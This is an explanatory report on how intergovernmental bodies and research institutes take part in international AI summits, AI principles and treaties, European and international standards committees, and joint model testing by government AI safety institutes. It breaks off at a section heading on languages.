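# Intergovernmental Bodies and Research Institutes in International AI Safety Coordination and AI Summits

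## The organisations and the summits they attend

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and, increasingly, its economic uses. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva is due to host the fifth in June 2027. Presidents, ministers and technology executives are the most visible attendees, but intergovernmental bodies and research institutes also attend. The intergovernmental bodies, which states run jointly, include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the agencies of the United Nations. The research institutes include Mila in Montreal and Concordia AI in Beijing.

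Many of these organisations worked on AI policy well before the first AI summit. When the UK government set out its plans for the Bletchley summit in September 2023, it named the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the standards organisations among the efforts it meant to build on. A summit host can draw on their knowledge, staff and reputation. It is less clear whether ministers listen to them in return or whether they merely attend.

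### Who pays and who directs

An intergovernmental body has states as its members, and some of these bodies include almost every state. The UN General Assembly has the broadest membership, and a speaker at a UN briefing on AI called it "the most universal and representative forum we have". The UN also holds its own meeting on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is separate from the summits and first met in July 2026. It features in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Two UN agencies, UNESCO (education, science and culture) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), have nearly the same membership as the Assembly. UNESCO's AI work is mostly about ethics. The ITU publishes technical standards and runs a yearly AI conference called AI for Good.

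Member states provide most of these agencies' funding, elect their heads and approve their programmes. An agency therefore answers to governments as a group and is vulnerable if a large contributor becomes dissatisfied. The United States, for example, gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. The ITU also admits companies and universities, which pay fees and join its technical work, but only states can vote at its governing conference.

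Other bodies have more restricted membership. The OECD has 38 members, most of them rich democracies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has 46 members, all European. Members fund and govern these bodies too. A smaller group can often agree faster, but states outside it may not trust its staff to be neutral. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) raises this as a difficulty with letting such a body run the summits, since China does not belong to the OECD. Summit guest lists group the European Commission, the EU's executive, with the international organisations, although it has powers over its member states that the OECD lacks.

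An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The UK's institute is part of its science and technology ministry. India's is part of a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU commended the creation of public institutions for this work. By early 2025, nine countries and the EU, but not China, had joined their institutes in a network.

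Governments fund the national AI safety institutes, set their remit and can change it. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the US government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Institute staff can sometimes test a model before its release, which few outside researchers can do, so they may well know more about it than anyone else at a summit except the developers. But they work for governments, so their attendance does not show that outsiders were admitted.

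Research institutes are the most varied group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of a university. Mila is a non-profit with close links to Montreal's universities, and it receives money from companies and the governments of Quebec and Canada. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London is independent of any university. It was founded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that remains its main funder. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elects its own fellows and runs its own affairs, but most of its money comes from the ministry that organised the Bletchley summit. Boards or university authorities direct these institutes, and researchers usually choose their own questions, within the limits of what funders will support.

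The memo by Velasco and colleagues has thirty authors from eighteen organisations, including Mila, Concordia AI, an institute at Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the systems that the summits were set up to discuss. According to a note in the memo, not every author agrees with every recommendation. With affiliations this mixed, calling someone "independent" requires saying what they are independent of. An OECD analyst is independent of AI companies but works for 38 governments, while a foundation-funded researcher can criticise companies and governments but still has to care about the foundation's priorities.

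Institutes can also host "Track 2" diplomacy, which the ITU describes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as informal talks among academics, former officials and civil society leaders on matters that their governments are unable or unwilling to discuss in public. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have organised such talks between American and Chinese experts. Participants worked through simulated crises as well as general principles, on subjects that included military AI.

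### The summit series

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Risks from the most capable AI systems |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI in the public interest, from work and culture to global governance |
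| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Development and inclusion, under the heading "People, Planet and Progress" |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The Bletchley summit had the narrowest scope. The UK government focused it on dangers that the most powerful AI systems, known as "frontier AI", create or make much worse, for instance by spreading knowledge useful for a biological attack. The participating states signed a declaration on the risks and backed a scientific report.

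According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the Seoul summit kept safety central and added two more priorities. Its best-known result was a set of commitments from sixteen developers. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect the files that contain the models, and publish plans before the Paris summit for handling severe risks. The ITU cites a tracker run by non-profit civil society groups, which rated six firms as fully compliant after the deadline, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. Outside groups tracked compliance because the summit series has no office of its own to do so.

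The Paris summit broadened the agenda considerably. The five themes in the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) are AI that serves the public, changes to jobs, innovation together with culture, trust, and the way countries govern AI internationally. India broadened it further in New Delhi, organising the work under seven headings, called Chakras. Only one was "Safe and Trusted AI"; the others covered subjects such as skills, scientific research and access to computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers saw the event as a natural progression from Paris, where the emphasis had begun to move from governance to commerce, and that to many it felt more like a trade fair than diplomacy.

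Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* attributes the pattern to geography, with each summit reflecting the character of its host. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities had a clear role at Bletchley and a much smaller one in New Delhi, where a specialist in farm advice services or Indian-language software might have had more to offer. A longer guest list at a later summit therefore does not necessarily mean more expertise on the questions that the first one took up.

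### Why the host decides

Unlike most big international conferences, the AI summits began without an organisation behind them, as Velasco and colleagues point out. Usually, governments sign a treaty that creates an organisation, whose secretariat (permanent office) calls the meetings, as with the yearly UN climate conferences. No treaty founded the AI summits, and they have no permanent secretariat or membership rules.

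Countries more or less volunteer to host the summits. The Swiss Federal Council announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it intended to hold one in Geneva, and the Swiss president confirmed this in New Delhi eight months later (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has said it will host in 2028, but this was still unconfirmed in April 2026, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026). They also write that small non-profits can only react, and struggle to plan their money or travel, because there is no open process for choosing hosts and no agenda beyond the next meeting.

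Without rules, the host government draws up the guest list, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts. Velasco and colleagues call this host-driven selection, and in practice the host also sets the agenda. This is quick, and a prime minister who picked the topic has a strong reason to make the event succeed. But the list can change from one summit to the next without anyone having to explain why, which invites suspicion of favouritism.

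A host can also set much of a summit's agenda before it contacts most participants. The UK government published its five objectives for Bletchley in the same week that it opened formal talks with other countries and AI developers, and one week after a minister met a group of civil society organisations. It called the process consultative, and the objectives drew on some views gathered earlier, but they framed the discussion from then on. For Geneva, outside input came earlier. Two Swiss organisations, ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich, gathered views in April 2026 and sent the government a report, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The government fixed its priorities that August, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The report could therefore have influenced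 the priorities, but the sequence does not prove that it did.

The ITU was more positive in 2025, writing that the summits had moved from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". "Recurring" is fair, but "structured" is harder to defend. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat in a July follow-up also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

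### Ways of taking part

Within the limits that a host sets, an outside organisation can take part in at least seven ways, and many organisations combine several.

- It can attend. This is the easiest kind of participation to check, at least for Bletchley, because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance included a list of confirmed governments and organisations.
- It can speak or chair. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, shared a stage in Paris with the French president and the Canadian prime minister, as a photograph in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* shows. A chair may have some hold over the record too. For the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries of the Bletchley roundtables, officials went over the main points with the person who had chaired each one.
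- It can prepare a report that governments have commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, agreed to lead the scientific report that came out of Bletchley. The UK government, in its statement as chair, promised him a team of academics and an advisory panel with representatives from the participating countries.
- It can join a working group or a steering committee. More than 800 people took part in the "contact groups" that met before Paris, the French foreign ministry reports, and some 30 countries and international institutions sat on the steering committee.
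- It can run an event before or beside the summit. The British Academy and the UK science ministry held a private roundtable in October 2023, one of four official events before Bletchley, with the aim of feeding into the planning.
- It can endorse the declaration, if it is the right kind of body. The Paris signatories that CNW (2025), a Canadian newswire, listed were states plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. In the text that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the only endorsers that are not states are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Neither list includes a research institute.
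- It can supply staff, advice or data. This work leaves few public traces beyond an acknowledgements page. A clear example comes from outside the series: the ITU thanked Robert Trager of Oxford and his team for advising on its own AI Governance Dialogue, where he also moderated a session.

### Presence, voice and influence

In a press release, all of these count as participation, but to judge their worth it helps to separate presence, voice and influence. An organisation has presence if its people are in the room, voice if the people who decide hear or read its views, and influence if it changes the result, for example by getting a topic onto the agenda that the host would otherwise have left off. Velasco and colleagues draw a similar scale for countries, from observing, through contributing to the discussion, to negotiating the final text.

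Participants complain most about the gap between having a voice and having influence. Hickok and colleagues, whose organisations ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but mostly keep them out of deciding which questions a meeting takes up. They are interested parties, and people who wanted more influence tend to notice its absence, but some of what they report is easy to verify. Civil society sessions were part of the main programme in New Delhi, yet these groups could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

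An organisation that does not attend a summit can still have a voice through a written submission. It can also have influence if the drafters of a declaration borrow wording from a document it published years before.

Influence is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a declaration echoes an institute's recommendations, the institute may have persuaded the drafters, or both may have read the same research. The host may also have invited the institute because the two already agreed, which is a realistic possibility whenever one government controls the guest list.

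The Oxford-led memo on the future of the summit series proposed, among other things, a small lasting secretariat and an agenda planned jointly by several hosts. Organisers of earlier summits attended the group's workshop, but eighteen months later the follow-up had to argue for both ideas again. Governments may still adopt these proposals, but so far good access to organisers has not changed how the summits run.

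Expert groups can also be unrepresentative. Thirty well-informed authors from Oxford, Montreal and Beijing leave out most of the world. Larger meetings have problems too. Around the time of the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) complained that the series had become overcrowded, and noted concerns that it was still sidelining civil society. There are therefore two separate questions about the participation of intergovernmental bodies and research institutes. The first is whether it gives governments expertise they would otherwise have lacked. The second is whether it adds voices that would otherwise be missing, especially from Global Majority countries, the economically marginalised states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania where most people live.

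## Principles, treaties and technical standards: who adopts them and who writes them

Intergovernmental bodies began writing rules for AI several years before the Bletchley summit. Adoption records are some of the firmest evidence of what these bodies have achieved, because they show which countries have accepted the rules and sometimes the exact date. They show less about who shaped the text, because a government can endorse principles it had no part in drafting, and a technical standard may not name the researchers who worked on it.

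Principles, treaties and technical standards differ in legal force. Principles state aims such as fairness or transparency, and governments accept them voluntarily. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that give final consent after signing. Technical standards are much more detailed and cover, for instance, how a company should manage risk. They are usually voluntary too, although a law can give them legal force by referring to them.

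### Principles from the OECD and UNESCO

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 as a recommendation to governments. They promote safe, responsible and trustworthy AI but create no legal duties. Governments outside the OECD can also adhere to them.

Adoption of the OECD AI Principles is still uneven. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, name four OECD members from the Global Majority (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and five non-member adherents (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay). Their list of adherents may be incomplete, but Egypt is the only African country on it. They argue that Global Majority countries should help originate agreements, not just be invited to sign finished texts. Adherence shows that Egypt and Brazil accept the principles, but it is weak evidence that either had a say in writing them.

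UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has a much larger potential audience, since the organisation had 194 member states when Okolo and Raji wrote. That figure is UNESCO's total membership, and a government did not have to sign anything or change a law to be included. Okolo and Raji write that several Global Majority members have gone further and adopted the Recommendation's ten principles, which emphasise human rights and dignity and extend to the environment.

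Latin America offers the clearest example of interest in UNESCO's Recommendation. In October 2023, Chile hosted a meeting of ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean that produced the Santiago Declaration, which adopts all ten UNESCO principles. The meeting also led to a Chilean-led working group on a regional council for AI, and ministers met again in Montevideo a year later. UNESCO membership did not require any of this, so it is better evidence of interest than the number of member states.

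Similar wording is harder to interpret. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide in February 2024 with seven principles that resemble the OECD's. Its drafters may have borrowed them from the OECD, but fairness, transparency and accountability appear in so many lists that they could have come from many other sources. The African Union's strategy of July 2024 is more distinctive and illustrates what a region can add when it writes its own text. Dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it, and its list of AI risks includes electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

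The OECD and UNESCO also do more than publish principles. For example, the OECD runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and UNESCO has a programme of readiness assessments. These activities may encourage compliance, but it is hard to tell whether they change how AI developers behave.

Some evidence from companies is discouraging. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) began *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the UN, which recommended involving affected people in AI development, partly to give them more power over decisions and partly to spot risks earlier. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system that each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Companies consulted people outside the development team mainly to increase value for customers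 or to comply with rules. The researchers concluded that this practice largely failed to serve the purposes in the guidance.

The survey sample may not represent the industry, because Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through a platform that pays research participants and the rest through their own online networks. The survey also did not compare countries that had adopted the OECD or UNESCO principles with countries that had not, so it cannot measure the effect of either text. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that government endorsement leads companies to follow principles.

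### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI. States that join must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also lists chapters on legal remedies, managing risks and impacts, and oversight.

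Governments that join the convention can either apply its principles and obligations to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. The EU says it will meet its obligations through its 2024 AI Act. Two governments can therefore join the same treaty and accept quite different duties regarding the companies that build most advanced AI.

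A Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted the text. All the Council of Europe's members took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. The eleven were Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States, which are observers of the Council, and Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay, which are not, so no African state took part.

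Helping to draft the Council of Europe's treaty gave non-member countries an earlier and easier way to join it, as well as a say in its wording. Under the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), only the Council's members, the EU and states that took part in the drafting can sign directly. Other countries must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited to join.

By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Dutch government's treaty record on Overheid.nl. Fifteen of the states are Council members, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The 27 EU countries do not appear separately because the EU's declaration applies the convention across its territory. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru took part in the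 drafting but had not signed. Okolo and Raji counted no Global Majority signatories as of July 2025. Uruguay became the first that September and was still the only one in late October 2026.

The convention was not yet in force either. As Wahl explains, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). That was still the only ratification in October, and it does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member of the Council. The United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day but had not ratified the treaty two years later, so counting signatures alone overstates how much governments have committed to.

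Organisations other than states had some access to the drafting. Data Phoenix, a trade newsletter, reports that 68 representatives from civil society, academia, industry and other international organisations were closely involved. In a statement carried by Irish Tech News, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, credited the text to an "open and inclusive approach" that brought in a range of expert perspectives.

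That is a sensible reason, but the secretary general was promoting the treaty at its launch. The figure of 68 also counts human rights campaigners together with companies, and their aims may conflict. It does not show whether any of them could propose amendments or were present when governments settled the disputed passages. The option of "other appropriate measures" for companies would be a good test of civil society's influence, but one would need to know who argued for and against it and who was present at the time.

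### From a proposal to an international standard

Most international AI standards come from private organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for national committees in electrical technology. Since 2017 they have run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42.

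Fort (2024) reports in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024. It had published 31 AI standards and was working on another 35. Its members include Brazil, Egypt, India and Rwanda, and participating countries have equal votes. A Global Majority country can therefore vote on an SC 42 standard before it is published. This is a stronger position than adhering to OECD principles after they are written, but the country also needs people with time to read the drafts.

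Fort's account and a shorter one by Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. A national member proposes a standard. ISO and IEC do not set the agenda themselves. They respond to demand, and the members show that the demand exists by approving the proposal.
2. A working group drafts the text. National bodies nominate its experts, who may come from companies, universities, governments or consumer groups. SC 42 has working groups on basic concepts, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI and computing methods. Each has a convenor, who runs the discussion and decides when the group has reached consensus.
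3. The drafters consult more widely and revise the text, often several times.
4. The national members vote, with one vote per country.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard. They charge for most of their standards, and these sales help to fund them.
6. The committee reviews the standard, typically after five years, although it can decide to start sooner.

A research institute has no vote of its own. It takes part mainly through the national committee, which settles the country's position and nominates experts. In Luxembourg, for example, ILNAS offers members of the national AI committee access to both SC 42 and its European counterpart (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). In many countries members pay a fee, which is small for a multinational but may be significant for a non-profit. ISO and IEC also have liaison categories for outside organisations, described in a European Commission overview,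 and Sankaran mentions the OECD among the bodies that work with SC 42.

The second step is probably the best time for an institute to join. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in European AI standards work, said that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies can offer their internal policies as a first draft, and whoever has a policy ready "can set the frame". A laboratory with a well-documented method for testing models could in principle do the same. By the time of the vote, it can only try to persuade the national body to ask for changes.

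The ITU and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also produce AI standards. Fort is doubtful about the ITU, although as a UN agency it would seem a natural choice for governments that want broad participation. Critics say that weak procedures have let poor or politically motivated proposals through, and some large American companies have stopped taking part. The IEEE, a professional association, is well established in the field, but a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States. Fort concludes that ISO and IEC are more promising, mainly because they are independent of governments and have a record of getting countries to agree on technical matters.

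### Counting the members of Europe's committee

Who sits on standards committees matters most where the law relies on their work, as the EU's AI Act does heavily. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and leaves much of the detail to standards. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The two organisations set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

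CEN and CENELEC put a finished draft out for public comment, and then their national members vote on it. If the Commission judges that the standard meets the Act's requirements, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Companies do not have to use the standard, but most will probably do so because it is the simplest way to show compliance.

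Earlier standards of this type dealt mainly with product safety, such as whether a toy would catch fire. Those for the AI Act must also cover fundamental rights, including protection against discrimination, so the committee needs different expertise. Engineers who can measure how often a hiring system makes mistakes are not necessarily good judges of how much bias is acceptable.

The most detailed count of the committee's members is in *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership, so the Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They also included people whom others had clearly described as members and a few from conference profiles and similar pages, for a total of 143 names.

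Of the 143 members, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 from other groups. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. The Observatory also examined the published lists of several national AI committees. For ISO, it cited a 2004 study because it found no newer figures.

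| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, 143 people identified | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| French national committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK national committee, 89 members | More than half | About one in five | Two people |
| ISO, 2004 study | About half, including consultancies | Less than 10% | 3% |

The national lists are more reliable than the LinkedIn search because they come from the standards bodies themselves. They also matter because national delegations hold the votes in JTC 21. The Dutch committee also fits the pattern, with 30 of its 52 members from industry.

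The figures for JTC 21 itself are less certain. The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and relies mostly on what people say about themselves. It sees no reason to suspect that this favours one group, but consultants can win clients by advertising their work on a standard, while civil servants gain little from doing so. The search may therefore have found a larger share of the consultants than of the officials.

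The size of the committee is also unclear. The European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, and the ITU put the number above 300 later that year. On these figures, the Observatory found between half and 70 per cent of the members. Around 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They came from 22 European countries, with observers from Japan and Canada.

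The European Commission's descriptions of the membership are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 it accepted that industry still made up the majority of participants. In February 2026 it wrote that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" accounted for more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login.

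The membership may have changed, or the people who answered may have differed from those who did not. Some consultants may also have described themselves as independent, which alone could reverse the result. If the Observatory had counted all 24 of its consultants outside industry, the industry share would have fallen from 55 to 38 per cent. Whether a consultant should count as industry depends on who pays them, and the committee's members do not have to disclose their clients.

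There is no official count of the experts by employer. The Commission says the membership list it has names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use what they heard in meetings are not to reveal who else took part or their affiliations.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that the drafts were not yet law and that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that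 build AI systems, which have much of the technical knowledge.

The European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026 on the complaint, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the EU's top court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society more, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudsman's office put this last point in the headline of its announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

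The Commission has a good argument for including companies, but it does not explain why their employees' affiliations should be secret. At present, the best public evidence about who writes these standards, which will have legal effect in 27 countries, is a campaign group's search of LinkedIn. Publishing a list of names and employers would take little effort and would let outsiders check claims about balance.

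### Members and influence

Even a perfect list of members would not show who has influence. Many members do very little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can also join through several countries at once. One anonymous expert described people from seven national groups who made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager.

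Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that non-profits, small firms and academics find it hard to contribute steadily to standards work, while multinationals keep teams of experienced specialists. Most experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted considered the barriers to civil society participation prohibitive, citing the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. A non-profit expert in the Observatory's report said that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

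EU law gives four European organisations a right to take part in standards work on behalf of small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They have no vote, but the EU pays them grants, which average €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation and €1.37 million for ANEC, the consumer organisation. The grants cover all their standards work, including subjects far from AI. Three of the four are active on AI, while the environmental organisation mostly monitors it. ANEC has experts in every working group of JTC 21, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

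These positions matter because a convenor or editor can steer a text in ways that an ordinary member cannot. Companies hold many of them at the international level. When the Observatory published its report, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened working groups. The Observatory found named editors for seven of the international standards on JTC 21's work list, and six of those editors represented companies.

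One dispute suggests how much influence such positions can give a company. SC 42 had produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage their use of AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and later became the editor for JTC 21's work on quality management. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the international standard for the AI Act's quality management requirements. Companies that already followed it would then have had little to change.

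Other members objected because ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations and their processes, while the Act regulates products. ISO also uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, until the members agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also concluded that the standard was unsuitable for the purpose.

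The companies did not get what they wanted here, despite their numbers and having an employee as editor, but they did secure a starting text that others had to argue against. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that the delay suited the companies. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC ones. Starting from international texts means companies face fewer conflicting rules. But civil society groups with seats in JTC 21 do not automatically have seats in SC 42, so they tend to join after the first draft has been written.

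The same dispute offers some support for wider participation. According to the expert on both committees, nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21, which has more rights advocates and academics. But the AI Act may have mattered more than their presence, because it gave all the members of JTC 21 a legal text to compare the definition with. An international committee with the same mix of experts but without such a law might still miss the problem.

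### Should AI safety institutes help write standards?

Fort proposes that government AI safety institutes take a larger part in writing standards. The institutes have technical staff and contacts abroad, and they do not depend on selling standards. National standards bodies are generalists that gather the views of others, and they may rely too much on industry. As a public body, an institute could give them technical advice and perhaps supply some experts for the working groups.

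The obvious objection is that standards take too long to write. ISO typically revises standards every five years, and a test for dangerous capabilities could be out of date within months. The European Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. By February 2026 it had not approved any for use under the AI Act and was considering guidance to fill the gap. If institutes joined SC 42 as advisers, the drafts might improve, but the rounds of consultation and voting would take just as long.

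Fort accepts this and compares three arrangements. In the first, the EU and the ten countries behind the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies, would write standards through their institutes. Fort rates this high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, because it would exclude most of the world. The second would add China, or consist only of talks between China and the United States, and Fort rates it in the middle for speed and legitimacy. The third is the advisory role in SC 42, which Fort rates high for legitimacy but low for speed and expertise. These ratings are one researcher's reasoned judgements and are not based on measurements.

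The three could also work together. Fort suggests that allied institutes could write a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42 to become an international one. This seems the most practical version of the proposal, but countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Rwanda would vote on a text that a small group of mostly wealthy governments had already written, which is close to the arrangement that Okolo and Raji object to. SC 42 could reduce the problem by inviting experts from those countries to join the early drafting, even if that slowed it a little.

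The institutes are government bodies, so they would not add many voices from outside government either. They would contribute expertise, though that is not guaranteed. When Fort wrote in 2024, the American institute was officially tasked with work on standards, but most of the others would have needed a broader mandate and more staff.

The case for the institutes is strongest on subjects close to their daily work. SC 42 began with vocabulary, then moved to risk management, and Fort found that standards for measuring and testing AI systems needed much more work. The institutes' testing experience would help here, but a test can become a useful standard only if different laboratories get similar results when they run it.

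## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a pilot to see how closely their test results would agree. They gave the same model the same school maths problems, and their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. To find the cause, they had to share their code and read the model's answers together. Two larger exercises followed in 2025, one on different languages and the other on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

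### The network and its change of name

The network grew out of the Seoul statement on safety science. Germany and Italy signed it, but neither became a founding member in its own right. Kenya took the final founding place instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a preview of the launch by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans to work together on research, testing and guidance, including shared ways of interpreting test results, and to involve countries in every region and at every level of development.

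In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had also removed from their names earlier that year. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026.

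### One model, three sets of scores

For the pilot, the three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the results. The maths benchmark was already too easy to distinguish between good models, but this mattered little because the institutes wanted to compare their methods.

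| Institute | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths came from the institutes' software, which set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final number in different ways. After the institutes corrected this, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points.

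The gap in reading comprehension came from a difference in methods rather than a mistake. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American approach is better for finding out what a model can do with help, and the basic one may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. If a law required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

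The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples only in English. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages

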